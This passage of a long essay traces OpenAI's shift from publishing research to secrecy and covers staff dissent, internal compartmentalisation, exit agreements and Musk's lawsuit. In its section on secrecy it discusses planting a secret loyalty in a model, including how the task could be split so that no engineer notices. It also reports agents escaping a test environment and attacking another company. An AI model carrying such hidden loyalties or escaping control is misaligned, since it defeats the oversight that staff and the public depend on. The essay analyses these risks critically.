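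OpenAI also changed its legal documents in this period. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that a lawyer for the company, in her closing argument, cited Altman as saying that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate of incorporation in 2022 and removed the reference to open source. The amendment may have been public only in the sense that anyone could read the filing. It is unknown whether OpenAI pointed it out to employees or whether any of them commented on it.

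### GPT-4

There is almost no record of what OpenAI's staff thought about the secrecy around GPT-4. Sutskever defended it to reporters, but he had probably helped make the decision. No internal announcement explaining the choice to employees seems to have become public, and no employee seems to have criticised it openly in March 2023, when outsiders were mocking the company's name.

Insiders' complaints about GPT-4 concerned its safety review. Campbell said Microsoft had deployed the model in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip that board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

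Sutskever's discontent took the same form. Before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever compiled memos about him that list patterns in his behaviour, starting with "Lying". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of these memos and Amodei's notes together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Fortune (2025) reports Sutskever saying that Altman was not the person who should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

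The man who defended keeping GPT-4's methods secret in March was accusing the chief executive of deceiving colleagues by the autumn. These positions are compatible, and the secrecy he had defended made his accusation more urgent. When a lab publishes its methods, outsiders can check some of what its leaders claim. Once it stops, much more depends on whether those leaders tell the truth to the few people still entitled to know. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board from 2018 to 2023, made a related point in her deposition, saying that the non-profit structure had needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed and that the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive was telling them.

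### What former employees objected to later

Jan Leike resigned in 2024 from OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus*, Leike wrote that OpenAI had neglected safety and given his team too few resources. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker found the team received 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

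In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to give a for-profit company full control of the business, with the non-profit keeping shares in it. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court to consider a brief against the plan. They included Campbell, as well as Gretchen Krueger and Jeffrey Wu, who had co-written the GPT-2 release report. The twelve wrote that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit people who worried about safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the non-profit would keep development ethical (summarised in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*). Ending non-profit control, they wrote, would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" (quoted by NBC San Diego).

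That is the strongest available evidence that OpenAI's staff took jobs relying on a promise, but the promise was that a non-profit would stay in charge. According to accounts of the brief, the twelve cite the Charter's mission and its commitment to assist a competitor. None of the accounts mentions the Charter's clause on publishing.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people, with no real check on the company's growth. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov had concluded that Altman lied to staff about agreements barring departing employees from criticising the company, and so inferred that Altman was probably insincere about the Charter too.

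If Markov is right, at least the people at the top planned the change and concealed it, rather than drifting into it. But his inference is weak. A lie about exit agreements in 2024 shows something about Altman's honesty then, but little about what OpenAI's founders meant when they wrote the Charter in 2018. Their earlier emails contain a seemingly sincere argument for secrecy on safety grounds. Markov's motives are also mixed. He works at Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, and a victory for Musk could have lowered their value.

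OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain and its mission would not change. The judge declined to accept the brief because it consisted of factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before her, and nobody cross-examined the twelve on it.

Less than two weeks after the brief, some former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in a public letter against the restructuring, according to Fortune. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's founders created a non-profit because they feared what would happen if a company with proprietary motives built AGI. Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, also warned of the non-profit's gradual loss of control. A norm can slip in almost exactly this way, but his warning was about control of the company, not publication.

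| Who objected | To what | Subject | When they put it on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam, February 2018 | Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla | Safety | Testimony in 2026 |
| Amodei, 2019 | Microsoft's veto over helping a competitor | Safety and Microsoft | Notes from the time, public in 2026 |
| Hao's anonymous sources, by early 2020 | Competition and fundraising at the expense of openness | Publication, money and culture | At the time |
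| Anthropic's founders, 2020 | Altman's candour and his attitude to catastrophic risk | Safety, Microsoft and control | Partly at the time, mostly later |
| Sutskever, 2023 | Altman's honesty | Control | Memos from the time, public later |
| Leike, 2024 | Lack of resources for safety work | Safety | At the time |
| The twelve former employees, 2025 | The end of non-profit control | Control | At the time for the restructuring, later for earlier events |
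| Campbell, 2026 | Products in place of research, and the closing of safety teams | Safety and commercial direction | Testimony after she left |

Publication comes up in only one row, alongside money and culture. No prominent employee is on record as having left OpenAI mainly because it stopped publishing.

### What silence can mean

An employee who stayed and said nothing when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods might have approved, thought it regrettable but necessary, or thought it wrong but feared for her job. An outsider could not tell which from her silence.

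The second possibility is plausible because computing power cost more than donors would give, and Microsoft, which supplied it, wanted a product. OpenAI's lawyer put a version of this to Campbell in cross-examination. She acknowledged that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Many of her colleagues evidently disagreed, or at least acted as if they did. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, large numbers of employees revolted, and he was back within days. Many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's lead, so the revolt doesn't show whether they believed in his leadership or were worried about their savings, but it does show that the critics who later testified were not speaking for the staff as a whole.

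Former staff talk more than current staff, and they tend to talk about whatever made them leave. But until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign promises not to criticise the company and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused, as *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes. The lack of complaints about GPT-3 or GPT-4 from people who left in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

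Since then a number of them have spoken freely and still said little about publication, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it wasn't their main concern. But the lawsuit shaped what they talked about. Musk's case depended on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so his lawyers had good reason to ask about safety teams and board control, and less reason to ask engineers how they felt when a technical report left out the number of parameters.

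Hindsight also makes the order of events seem neater than it was. IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, a 2025 interview with Hao, describes OpenAI's retreat from open research as something that seemed routine at the time and later proved a turning point. But the dispute over GPT-2 and Hao's own interviews from the period show that some people did not find it routine. Former employees can easily recall each earlier step as a warning or as sensible, depending on whether they now distrust the company or still admire it.

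Turnover causes the largest gap in the evidence. The twelve signatories of the brief worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, so even the earliest spent at most a few months there before the Charter. They probably did not rely on the launch post of December 2015 when they joined. Staff who arrived in the first two years and were still there for GPT-4 could best say whether the loss of openness surprised them. Sutskever has said more about it in public than most of that group, and he had expected OpenAI to become less open since January 2016.

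## Secrecy inside the lab and the ability of staff to check leaders

Former employees who criticised OpenAI after 2024 complained much more about what its leaders had kept from staff than about what the company had stopped publishing. A lab can have either kind of secrecy without the other. It can refuse to tell the public how it trained a model while letting any engineer on staff look it up, or publish every paper while hiding a planned merger from its researchers.

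Secrecy towards outsiders gives a lab reasons to keep secrets from its staff. A lab that plans to publish a technique in a few months gains little by hiding it from employees. But if the lab means to keep the technique secret permanently, telling fewer people makes sense, because anyone who knows it could leak it or take it to a competitor. Publication also informs a lab's own employees. In 2020, an OpenAI employee who handled customer contracts could read the GPT-3 paper and learn how the company had made its main product. To learn the same about GPT-4, that employee needed a colleague who knew and was allowed to share it.

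### Restricted projects at OpenAI

Compartmentalisation limits what each employee may know to what their own work requires. In 2024, while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model under the codename Strawberry, employees could discuss the project only with colleagues cleared for it. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report from July 2025, calls the practice "information tenting". Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule covered conversations in shared office space, and that some staff found it almost impossible to work under. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the rules but kept the principle of compartmentalisation.

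The stated purpose was to stop corporate espionage. OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to build the rival. OpenAI also vetted staff more closely and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. All three summaries rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence.

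Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, calls it "a very secretive place" in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). Staff communicated almost entirely on the messaging service Slack, which OpenAI divided into several workspaces with different permissions. The company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone had announced it internally. He attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny, including from Twitter users who ran automated programs to look for signs of coming launches.

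The same post describes the company as quite open in other ways. Researchers started projects without asking permission, and senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack. Three or four prototypes of Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with OpenAI's older programming model, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. French-Owen worked on products, so he may have seen less of the most sensitive research than others. But he left on good terms and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the secrecy.

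He also mentions that OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in his year there, so about 70% of the staff had joined after him. For most employees in mid-2025, restricted projects had been part of the job since they started, or soon after.

### Leaks and exit agreements

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that his supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had also written a memo to the board criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns.

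The following month, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox. They barred former staff for life from criticising the company, and also from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that let OpenAI take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, in which case the chief executive didn't know the terms on which his researchers left.

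OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers within days. It released most former employees from their promises and told them they would keep their shares. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such promises and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. In October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

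The exit agreements stopped employees who left from warning those who remained about problems they had seen, though current employees could still notice problems themselves. Because nobody could mention the agreements, recruits also couldn't take them into account when accepting a job. One employee's refusal and a week of press coverage were enough to end the practice, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders couldn't easily defend it once it became public.

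### How secrecy could weaken the check

Leaders who want to abuse their power usually need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, so that military robots running it pass every test and later take his side. A few people with exclusive access to a lab's best model could also use its skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

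Secret loyalty and exclusive access would both begin inside a lab, where employees would be the first people in a position to object. There is no public evidence that anyone at a frontier lab has attempted either. The worry about secrecy is that employees would be less likely to notice if someone did:

1. Staff can resist an abuse of power by their leaders only if they can see it.
2. To see it, they need to know about work other than their own.
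3. Secrecy that they accept for good reasons takes that knowledge away.
4. The same secrecy makes closed projects look normal.
5. A covert project would therefore stand out less than it would have at an open lab.

A case at Google supports the idea that staff need to know about a project before they can resist it. In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees had known. Within about two weeks, about 1,400 employees had signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Google later abandoned Dragonfly. Many employees were willing to object, but most could do so only after the leak. This is one case, and politicians and human-rights groups were also pressing Google, so the letter may not have been decisive.

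The claim that employees need to know about other people's work is less certain. Someone has to carry out a covert project, and an engineer asked to make a model secretly obey the chief executive would see the problem without knowing what other teams were doing. But a manager could divide the task. One engineer might prepare training examples in which the model follows orders from a certain account without question, and be told they are for emergency maintenance. Another might leave those examples out of the usual safety tests, and be told they contain confidential material. Each would have a reasonable explanation for her own part, and only someone who saw both parts would worry. There is no documented case of this at an AI lab, so how well it would work is conjecture.

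Dividing the work also brings in more people, any of whom might talk. That protection weakens as AI does more of the engineering. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that leading models were already building new products themselves. If a leader can give both halves of the task to a model that doesn't object, no engineer has to be deceived, and only staff outside the project can act as a check.

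### The same locked project in 2016 and 2026

An employee might notice that four colleagues have moved to a locked room and are using a large share of the lab's computing power. If she asks what they are doing, one of them might say he can't talk about it.

In 2016, Nadia works at a lab with a few dozen people and no product to protect. The company has said publicly that it will share its research, and she knows roughly what everybody is working on. She can't think of an ordinary reason for the locked room. At lunch, she asks one of the founders about it in front of other curious colleagues. If the founder refused to answer, people around the office would talk about it.

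In 2026, she works for a company of several thousand people. The four colleagues could be building an unannounced product, handling a customer's confidential data or protecting a training method from spies. All are good reasons for secrecy, and she has seen each before. She doesn't know the executive in charge, and asking about a project she isn't cleared for could make her look like a leaker, so she goes back to her desk.

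A locked room is weaker evidence of abuse in 2026 than it was in 2016, so Nadia can be less suspicious of one without being careless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one project in 1,000 is an abuse of power and that the lab restricts every such project. If it also restricts 1% of its honest projects, each 1,000 projects include one abusive restricted project and about 10 honest ones, so a restricted project has about a 1 in 11 chance of being abusive. If the lab restricts 30% of its honest projects, there are about 300 honest restricted ones, and the chance falls to about 1 in 300. For a locked room to be as alarming as before, abuse would have to become about 30 times as common.

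This reasoning doesn't depend on a psychological effect like the one in the penny-jar experiments, which failed to replicate. Nadia has less reason to investigate even though she reads her evidence correctly, unlike the engineers Vaughan studied, who misread the evidence about their damaged seals. The argument assumes that restricted projects have become much more common. The accounts of Strawberry and of the Slack permissions suggest that they have, but OpenAI has never published how many of its projects are restricted.

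An employee in 2026 also has some advantages. In 2016 no AI system could have helped anyone seize power, so Nadia would have had little reason to think about it. By 2026 she has probably read about secret loyalties, and she has watched former colleagues accuse their chief executive of dishonesty under oath. She might be more suspicious of a closed project as a result, even though closed projects are common. Nobody seems to have tested whether lab employees become more or less suspicious as secrecy grows, so the claim that closed projects come to look normal rests mostly on reasoning.

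French-Owen's account also suggests a cause unrelated to secrecy. Unrelated teams at the company often build similar things without asking permission, so employees are used to discovering projects they had never heard of. An unfamiliar project would attract little attention there even if nobody had restricted access to it.

### Protecting weights without hiding projects

Compartmentalisation helps protect models from theft. If every engineer at a lab can copy a model's weights, one careless engineer could expose them. Anyone who fears that a small group could misuse advanced AI also has reason to keep the weights away from spies and criminals. Restrictions can also guard against misuse by leaders. If two people must approve every change to a model and the system records who made it, an executive can't quietly retrain the model alone.

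But security of this kind limits who can copy or alter a model, which doesn't require hiding a project's existence from staff. A lab could give every employee a list of its restricted projects, showing who runs each one, how many people work on it and what share of computing power it uses, while still restricting access to the technical details. A foreign spy who got the list would learn something about the lab's priorities, but not how to build anything. Under tenting, only the top executives, whom the staff are supposed to check, can see into every project.

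A lab that keeps its work secret from outsiders can still be open with its own staff. French-Owen compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Los Alamos was among the most secret places in America, yet its scientists discussed the whole project at regular colloquia. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium, many workers watched dials without knowing what they were making. Both sites belonged to the same secret programme, so its leaders had some choice about how much to tell staff.

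OpenAI seems to have been between the two, even in 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter of October 2026, three dismissed safety employees wrote that until the week of their dismissal staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had reason to describe the company harshly, so their praise for its earlier culture is good evidence that secrecy about methods had not stopped internal debate, at least among safety researchers. Hao had found employees afraid to speak to her without permission by early 2020, but she was a reporter, and people who are guarded with the press can still be frank with colleagues.

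### Dissent in 2026

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that staff at the secretive labs have been outspoken in 2026. In July, after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for slower development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories at OpenAI. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there four months and left before any of his shares vested, as he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), two current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly confirmed some of what he said.

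Employees also changed company policy. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that angers them may lose them to a competitor. The researchers may be claiming too much credit, because executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash against AI. Even so, the report is decent evidence that staff can resist their leaders over things they know about.

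On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers who wrote the letter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so.

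The three gave different accounts of the reasons. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor.

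OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports that the company said each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

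Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either. If the company's version is true, it had a legitimate reason to act, and confidentiality may have kept it from explaining. But an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the rules for working with outsiders had been "developed in real time" during the investigation, and that people now had to guess what was allowed. Their claim that colleagues had become afraid to speak is plausible, but they made it just after losing their jobs.

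In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were arguing over whether to release them, keep them for internal use or stop training new models altogether. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Employees evidently knew about their companies' most sensitive models and were willing to talk about them, which counts against the claim that secrecy has left them ignorant.

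The dissent of 2026 counts less against the worry about a covert project. Staff may know that a powerful model exists without knowing what a particular executive asks it to do. The dissent also concerned dangers that many employees already knew about, such as agents that escape control and the race to build better models. Korbak could say publicly that he disliked OpenAI's conduct, but by his account he lost his job over how he talked to an evaluator. A company can tolerate a great deal of opinion while tightly controlling the information staff would need to uncover a hidden abuse.

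Mills reports that some insiders suggest labs keep their best models for internal use. The public would then have no direct way to find out what those models can do. Embedded evaluators might, which would make their position more important, though OpenAI and Anthropic can still remove confidential details from the evaluators' reports. There are serious safety arguments for the proposal, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it used models itself.

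### What whistleblower law covers

Employees who find something wrong have more legal protection now than when OpenAI was using its exit agreements. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter. The company doesn't have to inform a director or officer whom the report accuses.

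These rules are better suited to accidents than to abuses of power. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer like Nadia who comes across a strange project by chance. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive would, in a sense, be under its developer's control, and it might do no measurable damage for years.

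Other California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a crime or a breach of regulations. Nadia might struggle to use that protection too, because a locked room and a large computing budget aren't illegal. She would need to know what the four people inside were doing, and under the company's rules she could be fired for finding out.

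## Was the whole change ever debated?

When leaders openly propose a change, staff don't have to discover it for themselves. A leader at OpenAI could have reminded staff that the company promised in 2015 to encourage everyone to publish. The leader could then have asked whether the company should adopt the policy it had in 2023, which was to sell its best model and keep the model's size, data and training method private, partly so that competitors couldn't copy it.

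A debate of the whole change would have to consider the move from open publication to secrecy as a single question. The people it affected would have to take part, including OpenAI's staff, its donors and the outside researchers who built on its work. Whoever decided would also have to be free to say no. They wouldn't need to hold a vote, since a board could hear from the staff and then decide, but a meeting called after the company had signed a contract settling the matter would not count.

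It is hard to describe in advance where a change will end. Nobody in 2016 could have described GPT-4, but people could have asked whether OpenAI would ever withhold its methods to stay ahead of competitors. By early 2023, the company's leaders could have described exactly how open it had been at the start and how secretive it had become.

### The coin offering of 2018

OpenAI's leaders did once plan to consult the whole team, in January 2018, when they were considering an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, to pay for computing power. On 21 January Altman told Musk, in a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it. He planned to talk to the whole team the next day, ask them to keep the plan confidential and invite their views. He thought it "really important we get buy-in",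 and Musk agreed.

Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale, predicting a "massive loss of credibility". Brockman answered that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking", and by late March OpenAI had dropped the idea. The published emails don't show what the staff said, or even whether the meeting took place, so it is unclear whether the staff's opinion mattered or Musk's refusal was enough.

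Still, Altman intended to describe the proposed coin sale to the whole staff while the company could still abandon it. OpenAI was small enough for everyone to fit in one room. He could have asked the same people how much secrecy they would accept, and less than three months later OpenAI published a Charter that touched on that question. He likely treated the two subjects differently partly because a coin sale is a conspicuous event with a launch date, and some of the staff had already objected. When a company publishes a little less each year, there is no obvious day to call a meeting about it.

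### What people decided on each occasion

| Occasion | Question | Who had a say | What they left out about openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter, 2018 | Which principles should OpenAI follow? | Founders, staff and some outsiders | How much OpenAI could withhold, and whether competition was a valid reason |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Should OpenAI delay releasing a model's weights? | OpenAI, its partners and public critics | Withholding weights for good, or withholding methods |
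| The for-profit arm and the Microsoft deal, 2019 | How should OpenAI pay for computing power? | OpenAI's leaders and investors | What selling models would do to publication |
| The board crisis, November 2023 | Should Altman run the company? | The directors, then most of the staff | Publication altogether |
| The restructuring, 2024–2025 | Who should own and control the company? | OpenAI, Microsoft, two attorneys general and outside critics | Whether OpenAI still owed anyone its research |
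| Altman's principles, April 2026 | None that he put to others | Altman, as the named author | Publishing research |

The Charter comes closest to a debate about the whole change, because staff gave feedback on it while OpenAI could still change the text. But any employee who approved of publishing less for safety reasons had not been asked about keeping a product's size as a trade secret.

Employees gave a more formal kind of consent in March 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. According to a draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, all employees and investors signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. So around 100 people signed agreements based on the Charter, including its forecast about publishing. But in the same draft, OpenAI said that its day-to-day work would stay the same and that it was developing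 new technologies, "not commercial products", 15 months before it launched its first commercial product.

OpenAI also made a private decision about openness while critics were publicly debating GPT-2. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, describes the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's July 2019 investment. Microsoft received the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model, which the judge did not identify, for a year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that year. The restriction was narrow, but its purpose was commercial, and OpenAI accepted it four months before releasing the full GPT-2. Outsiders debating whether a lab might delay a release for fear of misuse could not have known that OpenAI had also agreed to withhold a model for an investor's benefit.

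Other changes appeared in documents that few people read. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the statements in OpenAI's annual tax filings. In the filing for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That sentence was gone by the filing for 2020. The filings were public, but OpenAI used them to report its mission, not to consult anyone about it.

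OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reversed the decision in less than a week, after most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. The people affected took part in that decision, but it was about who should lead the company. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's methods secret for eight months by then, and neither side made an issue of it. The episode shows that employees could overrule the board when nearly all of them wanted the same thing, so a lack of bargaining power doesn't explain why the staff of 2023 accepted secrecy.

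People outside OpenAI scrutinized its restructuring. After public objections to its December 2024 plan and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, OpenAI left the non-profit formally in charge. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. Gioino reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%. The foundation also appoints the company's directors, so it has more formal power than its stake alone would give it.

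The attorneys general could have gone to court, and OpenAI changed its plan partly because of them. Their job was to protect a charity's assets and purpose, and by then OpenAI had removed the reference to open source from its certificate of incorporation, so they no longer had much reason to ask about publication. The public also joined the debate over restructuring late. Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, according to the ruling on FindLaw, and one stated objective was to end the non-profit's formal control.

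On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection in Musk's case, Altman published five new principles for OpenAI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described them as more personal and more political than the Charter. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should come from "democratic processes" and not only from AI labs, and promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Brockman had made much the same promise on Reddit in 2015. Altman did not mention publishing research, or explain why the new principles included no commitment similar to the Charter's commitment to publish.

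Altman did return to GPT-2, calling OpenAI's fear of releasing its weights "a misplaced worry" that had at least taught the company to deploy its models step by step. If the worry was misplaced, OpenAI first departed from the publication norm because of a mistake. He could naturally have asked then whether the later departures were also mistaken, but he moved on to other subjects.

### Musk's lawsuit as a public review

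The closest thing to a review of the whole change was a trial over money. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reports more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of documents. OpenAI's four best-known founders had to explain under oath why the organization now differed from what they had set up in 2015.

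A fraud claim had survived the January ruling, but it did not go to the jury, which received three other claims. Musk accused the OpenAI defendants of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Giving money for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that a gift to a hospital creates one if it is for research on a particular disease, but not if it is for the hospital in general.

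Openness came into the case through that distinction. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a non-profit and be open source. His lawyer, Steven Molo, opened by describing a charity for the "safe, open development" of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In his closing argument, Molo said Altman and Brockman had failed to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations.

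The founding certificate could have helped either side. In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers quoted its commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" but omitted the last two words, "when applicable", which make the commitment conditional. A jury that found an open-source condition would also have had to decide what it covered. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI had published the methods but withheld the weights.

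In an internal email disclosed in the lawsuit, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described a move from open to closed in one sentence. Altman had told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded "an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was right about the direction five years before GPT-4, but he wrote this to colleagues at Microsoft, which later invested in OpenAI, and not to the donors.

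Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are more damaging, but they concern OpenAI's structure. While he and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the non-profit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed", because saying so would be a lie if they set up a for-profit company three months later. Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read as evidence of intent to deceive. They support the idea of a concealed plan, but the passages she quoted don't mention what OpenAI would publish.

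Musk was a poor representative for the researchers who had lost access to OpenAI's work, because his own record on secrecy was inconsistent. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted him with his "Yup" of January 2016, agreeing that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His inconsistency doesn't settle what OpenAI owed its donors.

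The review was narrow in other ways. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Gonzalez Rogers ruled human extinction outside the scope of the case. The jury therefore could not weigh the main safety argument for secrecy. Employees appeared only as witnesses. Musk asked the court to award the non-profit up to $134 billion, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the 2025 conversion. None of those remedies would by itself have made OpenAI explain how it built GPT-4.

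### A deadline that depends on a date

The jury had to apply a limitation period, or deadline for suing, of three years to the charitable trust claim and two years to the unjust enrichment claim. Each period began when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had that claim. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim failed if its period began before 5 August 2021, and the enrichment claim failed if its period began before 5 August 2022.

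Musk testified that he was excited about his co-founders at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). Microsoft had made deals with OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Musk said the first two had not troubled him, and Molo called the third "a horse of a different color".

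The Ringer (2026) described this testimony as an account of a "slowly dawning realization" whose last phase conveniently began around 2022, and doubted that it impressed the jury. Plenty of evidence counted against the testimony. Musk had said in a deposition that he suspected as early as 2017 that he was being "swindled". He received a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018. In September 2020, when Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

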